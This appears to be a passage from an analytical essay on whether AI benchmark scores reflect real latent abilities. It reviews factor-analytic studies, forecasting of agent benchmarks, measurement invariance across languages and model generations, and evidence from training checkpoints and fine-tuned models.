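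Writing the scales in advance at least partly answers Gould's complaint about reification, because nobody had to name a pattern after finding it in the scores. The rubric for logical reasoning, for example, had a definite meaning before any AI model answered a question, and success could have turned out to be unrelated to it. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues looked at the questions on which that demand was the highest or tied for the highest. Success tended to fall as the demand rose on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning, which few of the benchmarks test much.

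However, the random forest contains no ability levels. It goes straight from a description of the question to a forecast. The supplement also tests a formula that does use abilities. For each scale it calculates σ(ability − demand), where σ is the usual S-shaped function. It then combines these 18 values and the chance of guessing correctly into

forecast = [(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + x₁₉ʳ) / 19]^(1/r)

With r = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values give more influence to the weakest ability. The best of the three versions, with r = 0.25, had an AUC of 0.76. The random forest, which used no ability levels, scored 0.84 on new questions from the same benchmarks.

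The formula also fits the causal story poorly. For the AI model in the example, the four values are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. If the missing ability alone determined the result, the chance of success would be 12 per cent. The best version of the formula, applied to these four values, gives 57 per cent, because strengths partly make up for the weakness. (An AUC measures only the ranking of forecasts, so a 57 per cent forecast could still rank low.)

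A realist could fairly reply that the forest has learned the abilities without having labels for them. Someone who has watched one lorry on hundreds of hills might be able to predict from the gradient alone which ones it will fail to climb. The rule doesn't include the engine, but it works because the engine has limited power. The forest may well work the same way. But the same record would also fit a lorry whose tyres slip on steep roads, and nobody could tell which explanation was right without changing the engine or the tyres.

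Zhou and colleagues made no comparable change. They used existing questions, in which many demands rise together. Two pairs of scales correlate at more than 0.8, which makes it hard to tell which demand caused a failure. A proper test would rewrite questions to raise one demand while keeping the others the same, and check whether success falls where the AI model's profile predicts. If it did, the word "causal" would be much easier to defend.

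### Forecasts with a date

All these forecasts start with an AI model that already exists. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well the best agents would do in January 2026. It used a straight line to forecast a general capability score from the release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that score into a benchmark score.

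The study compared two single-number measures of capability: the first principal component of benchmark scores, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two AI models' answers side by side and choose the better one. It fitted each measure to older AI models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks.

| Route to the forecast | Typical error for the best models (points) |
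|---|---|
| Release date, then component | 8.2 |
| Release date, then Elo | 9.5 |
| Compute, then component | 10.5 |
| Compute alone | 11.9 |
| Release date alone | 12.5 |
| Compute, then Elo | 19.7 |

Using the release date to predict the component, and then the component to predict the benchmark score, reduced error by about a third compared with forecasting the score directly from the date. Each component excluded the benchmark it was used to predict, so the forecast wasn't circular. But forecasting from compute through Elo was less accurate than using compute alone, so an intermediate capability measure doesn't always help. Very few frontier models were available to test these forecasts.

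The two capability numbers agreed fairly well, with an R² of 0.74. This is mildly encouraging for realists, because choosing between answers in conversation is rather different from marking a test.

Pimpale and colleagues based their agent forecasts on Elo because scores were available for nearly all the leading models. They made separate forecasts for performance with a simple set-up and for the best performance anyone would achieve with elaborate prompts and tools.

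| Benchmark | Simple set-up, January 2026 | Best set-up, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.73 | no forecast |

In November 2025 Anthropic reported about 81 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest scores published by then. The forecast of 87 per cent was therefore probably about 6 points too high. The researchers had expected it to be too low, because their method made no allowance for reasoning models. They also assumed that scores could reach 100 per cent, but a few faulty tasks would make that impossible.

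An error of 6 points is good for a forecast made nearly a year ahead, but it is weak evidence for latent abilities. The forecast depended on the pace of progress as well as on the link between Elo and agent tasks. If developers had slowed down, it would have failed even if every score reflected one shared ability. It could also have been accurate because an error about the pace cancelled out an error about the link.

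The gap between the two set-ups is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to give each AI model a single number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks with the researchers' own simple tools and 62 per cent with the best public tools. Its score nearly doubled even though the model, and therefore whatever abilities it had, stayed the same.

### Which successes favour abilities

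On new questions from known benchmarks, a predictor that did not include abilities did just as well as the rubrics, so the rubrics' success there should barely change the probability that shared abilities exist.

Forecasts for stronger AI models are better evidence of latent abilities, because flexible predictors did so badly on them. Ruan and colleagues' small formulas must have captured something that stays the same as AI models improve, which a regression on 50 answers misses. But that something need not be a latent ability, because Thomson's overlapping elements or a common order of learning would also make a small formula work for stronger models.

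The best evidence for describing tasks by the abilities they require comes from new benchmarks, where the rubrics predict better than every rival method. But the advantage is modest and nearly disappears for reasoning models. Ruan and colleagues' record on new kinds of task is too short and mixed to support a conclusion.

A forecast for AI models built in a new way would be the most useful, because the explanations imply different results. Researchers could fit a formula to today's models and then apply it, unchanged, to models trained on very different text in a different order. The formula should fail if the old scores reflected only a common order of learning, but it should still work if they reflected an ability that all the tasks require.

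## Whether the dimensions stay the same across models, tests and years

If the dimensions extracted from benchmark scores stand for real abilities, much the same ones should turn up when other researchers choose different AI models and tests. They should also turn up both before and after September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Developers built these models differently from the ones in the earliest studies of such dimensions.

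### One dimension, three or eight

The earliest of these studies are now dated. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models from the GPT-3 era and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in 591 mostly small models, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

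Maimon, Cohen and colleagues extracted eight factors from a wider range of tests in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh needed only one factor for 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026), and Krakauer also found one in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026).

| Study | AI models | Tests | Dimensions | Variance explained |
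|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 weaker | 66% (general factor) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | 85% (their cut-off) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |

The positive correlations behind these results are easy to reproduce. Epoch AI compares benchmarks by how they rank AI models, and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

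The number of dimensions varies between studies, partly because researchers use different rules to choose it. Haznitrama and colleagues and Krakauer used parallel analysis, which shuffles each column of the score table separately to destroy any relation between tests. They counted a component only if it was larger than those from the shuffled tables. Maimon and colleagues instead required their factors to explain 85 per cent of the variance, so that figure is not a finding. Ruan and colleagues kept three components largely because three gave the best forecasts.

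The choice of tests matters too. Ilić and Gignac took nine of their twelve tests from parts of MMLU, and their three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more. They acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models picture puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on eleven common benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, but a factor extracted from the usual benchmarks may not extend to a test this different.

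Some dimensions also depend on which AI models are included. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on the language modelling factor (correlations of 0.44 and −0.50). Maimon and colleagues studied only instruction-trained models, so their data lacked this contrast.

A realist would at least hope that tests that group together in one study also group together in another. Six tests loaded at more than 0.8 on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor: GSM8K, MATH, TruthfulQA, a pattern-matching task in ordinary language, a test of social bias and a test of recognizing toxic comments. In Maimon and colleagues' analysis, the counterparts of these tests load most heavily on six different factors. Some splitting is expected with eight factors instead of three, and the two groups administered some tests differently.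 Burnell and colleagues' model also fit the data poorly. Its RMSEA, the measure of misfit that Kearns used, was 0.26, while Ilić and Gignac treat 0.08 as the limit for an acceptable fit. Even so, it is hard to say which of the six factors corresponds to the original reasoning factor.

Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their factors by removing 30 per cent of the AI models at random. Every factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction, where 0 degrees means identical and 90 means unrelated. But when they used principal components on the same table, the match with their factors ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. So the factors changed much less when some data was removed than when the method changed.

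### The general component before and after reasoning models

Krakauer asked directly whether the general component changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 AI models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and divided them into four periods. This is how the first principal component of four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark HumanEval) developed:

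| Period | AI models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general component was strongest when every company took the same approach of training larger models on more data, and that it weakened once companies began to specialize, particularly in reasoning.

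The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four AI models. With so few, even unrelated scores can correlate strongly by chance, and the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would capture nearly 60 per cent of the variance on average. The 64 per cent figure is therefore compatible with no general component, but the sample is also too small to rule out one as strong as before. Krakauer describes this part of his results as provisional and notes that he couldn't apply parallel analysis to it.

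The decline between the second and third periods is a little better supported. When he added GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven AI models in each. The second period lasted about a year, long enough for general progress to have raised its figure, though he argues that progress can't explain the fall because hardly any happens within six months.

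Krakauer's most useful analysis removes the time trend from the whole table. Nearly all benchmark scores rise from year to year, and Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates therefore inflates correlations. GPT-2, from 2019, will lose to a 2025 model on practically any test. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each AI model was above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores.

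With the trend removed, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive. Their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Parallel analysis of this sample of 19 AI models still retained only one component. So the correlations are not simply the result of scores on all the benchmarks improving at the same time.

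However, a straight line may not remove the whole trend. Krakauer's own fits to the record scores favour a curve over a line for three of the five benchmarks. Removing the trend also doesn't remove differences in size and budget, which can be enormous even between AI models released in the same week. It answers Sober's objection about Venice and London fairly well, but does not rule out the rival common causes.

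### A small rotation and some forced trade-offs

The weights of a component can be pictured as a direction, which may turn as new AI models are added to the table. With four benchmarks, the direction never turned by more than 0.6 degrees, but with five it turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added. Krakauer calls this his most consequential result and takes it as a sign that the meaning of general intelligence, as measured by these benchmarks, changed.

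That reads too much into a 6.4-degree turn. Leaving the same AI model out of the final table turns the direction by 5.6 degrees, so that one model accounts for most of the effect. The turn also makes almost no practical difference, because with one component this dominant, scores calculated from the old and new weights would correlate above 0.99.

Krakauer then subtracted the first component from every score and correlated the remainders. MATH and GPQA formed one cluster, with a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval formed another, at 0.53. MMLU belonged to neither. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, the strongest being −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA. He concludes that, apart from the general component, AI models gain in one skill at the expense of another.

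Arithmetic alone would produce most of these negative correlations. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so after it is subtracted, each AI model's five residuals must add up to about zero. If one residual is above zero, the others must average below zero. When the five have similar variances, the average correlation between them must be about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24.

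The clustering of benchmarks is more informative, but it changed between periods. From the second period to the third, the leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 to 0.13, and the one between GSM8K and HumanEval fell from 0.41 to 0.32. The negative correlation between GSM8K and GPQA hardly changed. Krakauer concludes that the broad division between reasoning and routine execution is real, but that the finer structure depends on which AI models are in the sample. Even the evidence for the broad division is tentative, because each period had seven AI models and only 8 per cent of the variance was left to analyse in the second period and 23 per cent in the third.

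### Measurement invariance

Correlations between tests can change even if the tests still measure the same thing. Whether they do depends on measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test full of long stories in English lacks it if one group consists of native speakers and the other of recent immigrants, because two people who are equally good at mathematics would get different scores.

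In a factor model, invariance requires each test to keep the same loading, on the original scale of its scores, and the same expected score at a given ability. The correlations between tests can still change. Suppose four tests each equal the same ability, with variance 0.9, plus an independent error, with variance 0.1. Any two tests correlate at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90, and the first component captures 92.5 per cent of the variance.

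If the abilities of a later group of AI models are half as spread out, the ability variance falls to 0.225. The correlation then falls to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.1) = 0.69, and the first component's share of the variance to 77 per cent, even though the tests and the ability are the same. Leading AI models that all score near the top of old benchmarks may be such a group, so Krakauer's percentages could fall even if a single ability produced the scores throughout.

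Invariance can also fail without changing any of the correlations. If writing out a long chain of reasoning added 10 points to mathematics scores at every level of ability, the correlations would be the same among reasoning models as among older ones. But a reasoning model and an older model that both scored 60 in mathematics would not be equally able. Ruan and colleagues assumed invariance when they left the model family out of their third equation, but their test cases included no reasoning models.

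To test this properly, researchers would fit one factor model to both kinds of AI model, require the loadings and expected scores to be equal across both, and check whether the fit gets worse. This test would need far more than four reasoning models.

### The same questions in eleven languages

Translation offers an easier test, because the same AI models can answer the same questions in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used answers from just over 100 AI models with fewer than 20 billion parameters to school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. It fitted item response models to each language separately.

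The questions' difficulties were moderately consistent across languages. For both benchmarks, the average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5, with 0.72 for German and Russian in mathematics and 0.19 for French and Telugu. The questions' discriminations were barely consistent, with a correlation of about 0.1.

Dhar and colleagues then checked individual questions for failures of invariance, known as differential item functioning. Some languages are harder for AI models overall, so the researchers first aligned the scales using the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank changed least. Of the remaining questions, 48 per cent of those in mathematics and 32 per cent of those in general knowledge were still significantly easier or harder than in English. For these questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points.

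A bad translation can produce a different question, so the difficulty should change even if the ability is the same. The unstable discriminations are harder for a realist to explain, because discrimination in an item response model measures how strongly success depends on the ability, and that dependence seems to change with the language.

The ranking of AI models still held across languages. Dhar and colleagues chose the half of the questions that were most informative in one language and used them to rank unseen AI models in another. With the simplest item response model, this ranking correlated with the full ranking at 0.95 in mathematics and 0.88 in general knowledge, since errors in single questions mostly cancel out in a total. But choosing questions by their average accuracy, without estimating any ability, worked just as well, so the result supports an instrumentalist view as much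 as a realist one.

### Equal totals, different answers

In a one-dimensional item response model, an AI model with more ability has a better chance on every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, relaxed this rule for 1,348 AI models and 5,761 BBH questions. They gave each AI model and each question a position on a two-dimensional map, so that

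log-odds of success = ability + easiness − distance on the map.

An AI model can then be better than its overall ability suggests on the questions near it, and worse on those far away.

A small model based on Microsoft's Phi-3 answered 3,253 questions correctly, and a much larger one from DeepSeek answered 3,239, yet on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since two equally able test-takers will get different questions wrong. To test whether the map captured more than chance, Luo and colleagues withheld a tenth of the answers of 100 AI models and predicted them. Their predictions already accounted for how well each AI model did on each task and each type of correct answer. Adding the map still raised the average probability given to the actual result from about 70 to 72 per cent, and it helped in all ten repetitions.

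Part of the pattern has little to do with ability. On a BBH task about who is lying, one AI model got all 122 questions right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another model got all the "No" questions right and none of the "Yes" questions. Both would score about 50% overall, which would make them look equally mediocre at logic.

When Luo and colleagues left such answer tendencies out of the scores, the Phi model dropped from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The typical AI model moved 61 places. But it isn't clear that the new ranking is closer to true ability. In a separate experiment with 17 AI models, a similar correction made the ranking agree less with one obtained by scoring the full text of the answers instead of their letters.

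### Two abilities within planning

A dimension can also split when researchers test it in more detail. In a general set of tests, planning would be one more test that loads on the general factor. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds to 11 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They reported in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026) that two abilities described the answers better than one.

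They compared two ways of combining abilities. In a compensatory model, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. In a non-compensatory one, the chances multiply:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If an AI model exceeds a question's first demand by 2.2 and falls short of the second by 2.2, its chances of meeting them are 90 and 10 per cent. The non-compensatory model multiplies these chances and predicts a 9 per cent chance of success, while the compensatory model adds the two differences and predicts σ(0), or 50 per cent. On withheld answers, adding a second ability to the compensatory model barely improved its predictions. The non-compensatory version raised the average probability assigned to the actual result from 70 to 72 per cent.

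Huang and colleagues also cite BIC, which is similar to Akaike's criterion but penalises extra parameters more heavily as the sample size grows. Their published values imply a sample size of nine. With ten or more, the same calculation would favour one ability, so the withheld answers are better evidence than BIC.

The researchers call the first ability operational reasoning, which means judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second, structural enumeration, means working out which situations can ever be reached, or which must occur on the way to the goal. Larger models and written-out reasoning improved the first, but the second barely improved. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models, which may well be better at structural enumeration. The models also got only 3 per cent right on one of the tasks, which leaves little room for differences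 to show.

Unlike the other studies, this one includes experiments. The researchers gave a model a complete and correct list of the situations it could reach. Its accuracy on questions about those situations rose from 57 per cent with ordinary written-out reasoning to 70 per cent with the list. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a misleading list lowered accuracy. Across all the questions, the correct list raised the estimate of the second ability but did not change the estimate of the first.

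The experiment supports two separate dimensions better than any correlation does, although the gain was small or absent on the other two kinds of question that depend mainly on the second ability. The list also did part of the task for the model. So the experiment identifies a step where the model fails, but that step may not correspond to an ability the model has to some degree.

### Layered abilities and the price of flexibility

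Realists can explain these different counts by treating abilities as layered, as the psychologist John Carroll did for human abilities in 1993. He put general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. On this view, a varied battery will mostly reveal the top layer, while a set of planning questions will reveal differences near the bottom. The second component on which Claude models did so well could be another narrow skill.

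A layered model of ability can reproduce the two median correlations that Epoch AI found between benchmarks, one within categories and one across them. Suppose every benchmark loads at 0.89 on the broad ability for its category, and every broad ability loads at 0.93 on general ability. Two benchmarks in the same category should then correlate at 0.89², or 0.79, and two in different categories at 0.89² × 0.93², or about 0.68.

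New abilities can also appear. If nobody in a village can read, tests won't produce a reading factor, because factors reflect differences between people. Once a few villagers learn to read, that factor appears as a new dimension, and the old abilities are still there. A realist can say the same about AI models before and after September 2024.

Because the layered model had two loadings to adjust, its exact match to the two medians is weak evidence for it. This flexibility also weakens the support that realism gets from results that do fit. Suppose that, under rival theories without shared abilities, a new sample has a 40 per cent chance of showing one dominant dimension. If a realist gave that result an 80 per cent chance beforehand, finding it doubles the odds in favour of realism. If the realist considered one, three and eight dimensions equally likely, each had only about a 33 per cent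 chance, and the same finding counts slightly against realism.

Ilić and Gignac predicted in advance that they would find a general factor above four broad abilities taken from research on people: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. The general factor appeared, but the four-ability layer failed because the fitted model gave two of the abilities negative variances, which are impossible. They replaced that layer with a structure derived from the same data, including three special allowances for pairs of similar tests. Near-duplicate tests may have contributed to this failure, as the two history tests correlated at 0.97.

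Maimon and colleagues came closest to testing a fixed set of dimensions on a later generation of AI models. They estimated their factors from 48 older models and used the same factors to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42, so the typical gap between reconstructed and actual scores roughly doubled. In another of their tests, which left out one model at a time, the error was only about 0.10, so the newer models' absence from the original data doesn't explain the rise alone. Maimon and colleagues conclude that newer models still differ mostly along the old factors, and point out that a few related models caused the largest errors.

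## Whether differences between models reveal an ability inside each model

Newer AI models may well continue to differ along the same factors as older ones, as Maimon and colleagues think. That would support the common-cause claim, which is about why some models score higher than others. But the inner-ability claim is about what produces each model's scores, and even a perfectly stable set of factors might provide no evidence about that.

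### Einstein and the fruit fly

Borsboom and colleagues discuss the idea that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. This idea treats intelligence as something at work inside Einstein, whereas intelligence researchers mostly compare people. Their factor models can support the claim that Einstein outscores John because he is more intelligent, but do not describe how either man arrives at an answer.

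Part of the argument is that a cause has to vary along with its effect. Intelligence varies between people, so differences in intelligence can cause differences in scores. But the usual factor model gives each person one fixed value, so Einstein's intelligence can't vary along with his answers. Borsboom and colleagues argue that imagining a less intelligent Einstein, who would surely have scored lower, still only compares him with other people. An Einstein with the intelligence of a fruit fly would certainly fail the test, but that follows from the difference between people and fruit flies and doesn't show how Einstein's mind works.

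They contrast intelligence with height. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man, so raising one person's height has the same effect on reach as replacing him with someone taller. Nobody has shown that the same is true of intelligence.

They also describe Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence isn't one of these steps. If "intelligence" is shorthand for whatever makes the steps go well, it would stand for different things in different people. John and his equally intelligent nephew Peter may fail the same question, John because he forgets patterns and Peter because he can't rotate shapes in his head.

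The psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues tested the inference with simulated people, giving some one factor and others two or more. When they compared these people at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted very well, even though most of the people had a different structure.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a constant can't be a cause. The thickness of a bridge's cables stays the same for years, yet it helps explain why the bridge stays up. But the argument doesn't need this step. The height example depends on whether changing one individual has the same effect as replacing that individual with another, and comparing individuals can't show whether it does.

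### A correlation that reverses inside each model

Here are invented scores for four AI models. Each took two tests at three points late in its training, as its developer added more and more mathematics to the training text.

| AI model | Mathematics (early, middle, end) | Reading (early, middle, end) |
|---|---|---|
| F | 20, 25, 30 | 42, 38, 33 |
| G | 35, 40, 46 | 52, 47, 43 |
| H | 50, 56, 60 | 66, 61, 58 |
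| J | 66, 70, 75 | 74, 71, 65 |

Mathematics and reading scores correlate at 0.99 across the finished models. Within each model, the correlation is about −0.99 or lower, because reading gets worse whenever mathematics improves. Pooling all twelve results still gives a correlation of 0.86, because the models differ from each other much more than any of them changes.

Some algebra shows why. Suppose a model's mathematics score is L + t and its reading score is L − t, apart from constants. L is the model's general level, which might depend on the developer's budget, and t is how far training has shifted towards mathematics. If L and t are unrelated, with variances V_L and V_t, the pooled correlation is

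(V_L − V_t) / (V_L + V_t)

Suppose two test scores equal L + t and L − t, where L differs between models but is fixed within each one, and t varies independently of L. If L has a standard deviation of 15 and t has a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between the scores across models is (225 − 16) / (225 + 16), or 0.87. Within one model only t varies, so the correlation is −1.

A straight line fitted to the finished models' scores predicts a reading score of about 49 for a new model that scores 52 in mathematics, which is probably about right if the model was built in the usual way. If more training raised model J's mathematics score to 80, the same line would predict a reading score of 70, but J's own history suggests about 60.

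A realist can still say that L is an ability and that late training merely trades one special skill for another. The numbers are equally consistent with L being a budget, and we could not determine which it is from correct forecasts for new finished models, however many we made.

### Measuring the same model more than once

Repeated measurements of one person are hard to collect because the person remembers the questions and takes years to change. They are much easier to collect for an AI model because developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, throughout training, and researchers can give every checkpoint the same tests.

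A trained language model also normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore ask it the same question a hundred times and count the correct answers, which with a person would require wiping their memory after each attempt. The count depends partly on a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. With no randomness, a model that was right 82 per cent of the time may be right every time.

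Whether two checkpoints are the same individual is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture. By that standard, every checkpoint is a different model, and a training run is more like a line of close relatives than one person growing up. A model family is even less like one individual. The first component rises steadily with log compute within a family, but the members are separately trained networks that share a recipe.

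Still, training offers an approximate test, because it changes an individual model's score. Researchers can check whether a model that improved through training resembles one that was better from the start.

### Ability estimates during training

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of questions by comparing different models. They then used these estimates to track six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, through training. Each model had between 61 and 94 checkpoints.

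Their method also chooses the questions. After each answer it updates the ability estimate and selects the question that should be most informative, according to the formula

information = a²P(1 − P),

where a is the discrimination and P is the chance of a correct answer. With a discrimination of 1.5, a question exactly at the model's level has an information value of 0.56, and one that is two units too easy has a value of 0.10. Later checkpoints therefore get harder questions.

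With 100 questions per benchmark, the order of the checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.85 with estimated ability and 0.64 with the percentage correct on random questions. The correlation with estimated ability was 0.98 on HellaSwag and 0.95 on ARC Challenge, but only 0.67 on MMLU. On HellaSwag, OLMo2-7B's accuracy on 500 random questions stopped improving in the last 30 per cent of training, while its estimated ability kept rising.

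So a scale built by comparing different models also puts the stages of one model's training roughly in order. A realist would hope for this result, but a common order of learning would also produce it, because the questions that weak models fail would also be the ones that each model learns last.

These estimates used a separate scale for each benchmark, and the correlations ignore direction, so a steady decline would count as much as a steady rise. Hofmann and colleagues had first tried a single scale for all six benchmarks. During training, Amber-6.7B got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, but its estimated ability on the single scale went up. This happened because the scale gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend.

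TruthfulQA was one of the eight benchmarks in Ruan and colleagues' general component, so a higher TruthfulQA score counts towards that component when analysts compare models. Yet Amber's score fell as its training went on. One could reply that truthfulness isn't really an ability, since a model that learns more from human text also picks up more human misconceptions, but the general component still includes TruthfulQA.

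This result covers only one model and one benchmark. For a proper test, researchers would look for factors in the scores of checkpoints from a single training run. Most scores rise during training and would correlate for that reason alone, so researchers would have to analyse the changes from one checkpoint to the next. If those changes showed the same dimensions as the scores of different models, that would be the first direct support for the claim that the abilities exist inside each model.

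### Fine-tuned versions of the same base model

Another way to approximate studying a single model is to compare models with the same starting point. Many public models are fine-tuned from a few base models, which means that they were made by training a base model a little further. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a confounder, meaning that it affects several capabilities at once and so makes them correlate even if none affects another.

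Jin and colleagues analysed the scores of 4,576 models on six leaderboard benchmarks. Three principal components captured about 97 per cent of the variance. They then identified the base model for 3,360 of the models and repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight most common bases. On a scale where 0 means identical, the components for five of these bases were within 0.03 of each other, while those for the other three were at least 0.23 away from the five. Missing scores for models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B were also predicted more accurately from those models alone than from the whole leaderboard.

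The causal analysis rests on two main assumptions. Benchmark scores are weighted sums of a few capabilities, with the same weights for every base model. Within each base model, the capabilities also form a chain of causes:

z₁ = ε₁
z₂ = w₁₂z₁ + ε₂
z₃ = w₁₃z₁ + w₂₃z₂ + ε₃

Each ε is a separate source of variation, such as a fine-tuning choice, and these sources should be independent. The causal weights w may differ between base models.

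To find the capabilities, Jin and colleagues first split each group's scores into independent sources, using a technique that works only if the sources don't follow a bell curve. They then searched for one set of capabilities that would fit the chain in every group. Four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, fitted well, with a misfit of 0.04, where 0 is an exact fit. The researchers interpret z₁ as general capability, z₂ as instruction following and z₃ as advanced mathematical reasoning.

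These names need some caution. The method can identify each capability only up to a mixture with those before it in the chain, so Jin and colleagues chose the mixtures that best matched single benchmarks. The resulting z₃ is almost exactly the score on MATH, the competition mathematics benchmark, which makes it hard to see as the discovery of a latent ability.

They also intervened by fine-tuning models on the instructions in IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, with answers written by GPT-4. If instruction following helps with mathematics, MATH scores should rise as well. The table gives the percentage correct before and after fine-tuning.

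| Base model | IFEval | MATH, hardest level | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 |

Jin and colleagues take these results as support for the causal link, which they say is stronger in Qwen models. The support looks thin because only the Qwen models improved at mathematics, and the two models with the largest IFEval gains didn't. Gemma was not one of the four base models in the causal analysis. The IFEval gains are also hard to interpret because the models had trained on that benchmark's instructions.

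The experiment is also a small version of a test that could distinguish a shared ability from rival explanations, in which researchers improve one skill and test the others. Scores on BBH hardly changed, and scores on the other benchmarks didn't consistently improve. The training evidently didn't raise an ability that all the tests share, though a realist can argue that the 500 or so examples taught the models only a format.

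The chain isn't very stable either. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, z₁ became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the link from z₁ to z₂ seems to depend on the choice of base models. The link from z₂ to z₃ was more stable, but it could come from differences between the teams doing the fine-tuning. A team with good instruction data probably has good mathematics data too, which would violate the assumption of independent sources.

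Controlling for the base model removes an important source of misleading correlations, but the rows of the table are still different models. Comparing them is like comparing identical twins raised in different homes, which gives better evidence about one person than comparing strangers but doesn't show one person changing.

### Succeeding reliably when trying

Perhaps an AI model can have real capabilities without any single inner cause. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks to avoid assuming that a language model is an agent.

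They illustrate the idea with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer proves little, since he could have guessed. A mistake in bad light doesn't show that he lacks the skill, because someone can have a capability without showing it in every performance. Even a long run of correct answers isn't enough if he has memorised these particular vases, or is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

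Language models do something similar. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking for shared words. It did much worse on examples designed so that these shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

On this account, there is a fact about whether a model can add two-digit numbers, even if no "adding ability" can be found inside it. One model might add by carrying digits, as children do at school, and another by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Harding and Sharadin even allow that someone can detect forgeries by using a rule of thumb that works for every vase. John and Peter could likewise have the same ability even though they think in different ways.

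Forecasts from a few dimensions are some evidence that models have capabilities in this sense. People already use a model's results on general benchmarks to infer what it can do on untested tasks, and a formula that has predicted accurately in the past makes the inference more precise. If the formula forecasts that a model will solve 80 per cent of school mathematics problems, that is a reason to think the model can solve such problems, even before anyone has tested it on them.

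However, the support is for the ability to do a particular thing, and "general capability" doesn't name anything a model could try to do. A forecast score also depends on test conditions, such as whether the prompt asks for written-out reasoning. Harding and Sharadin would say that the prompt changes a model's performance but not its capability, so no single score measures the capability by itself.

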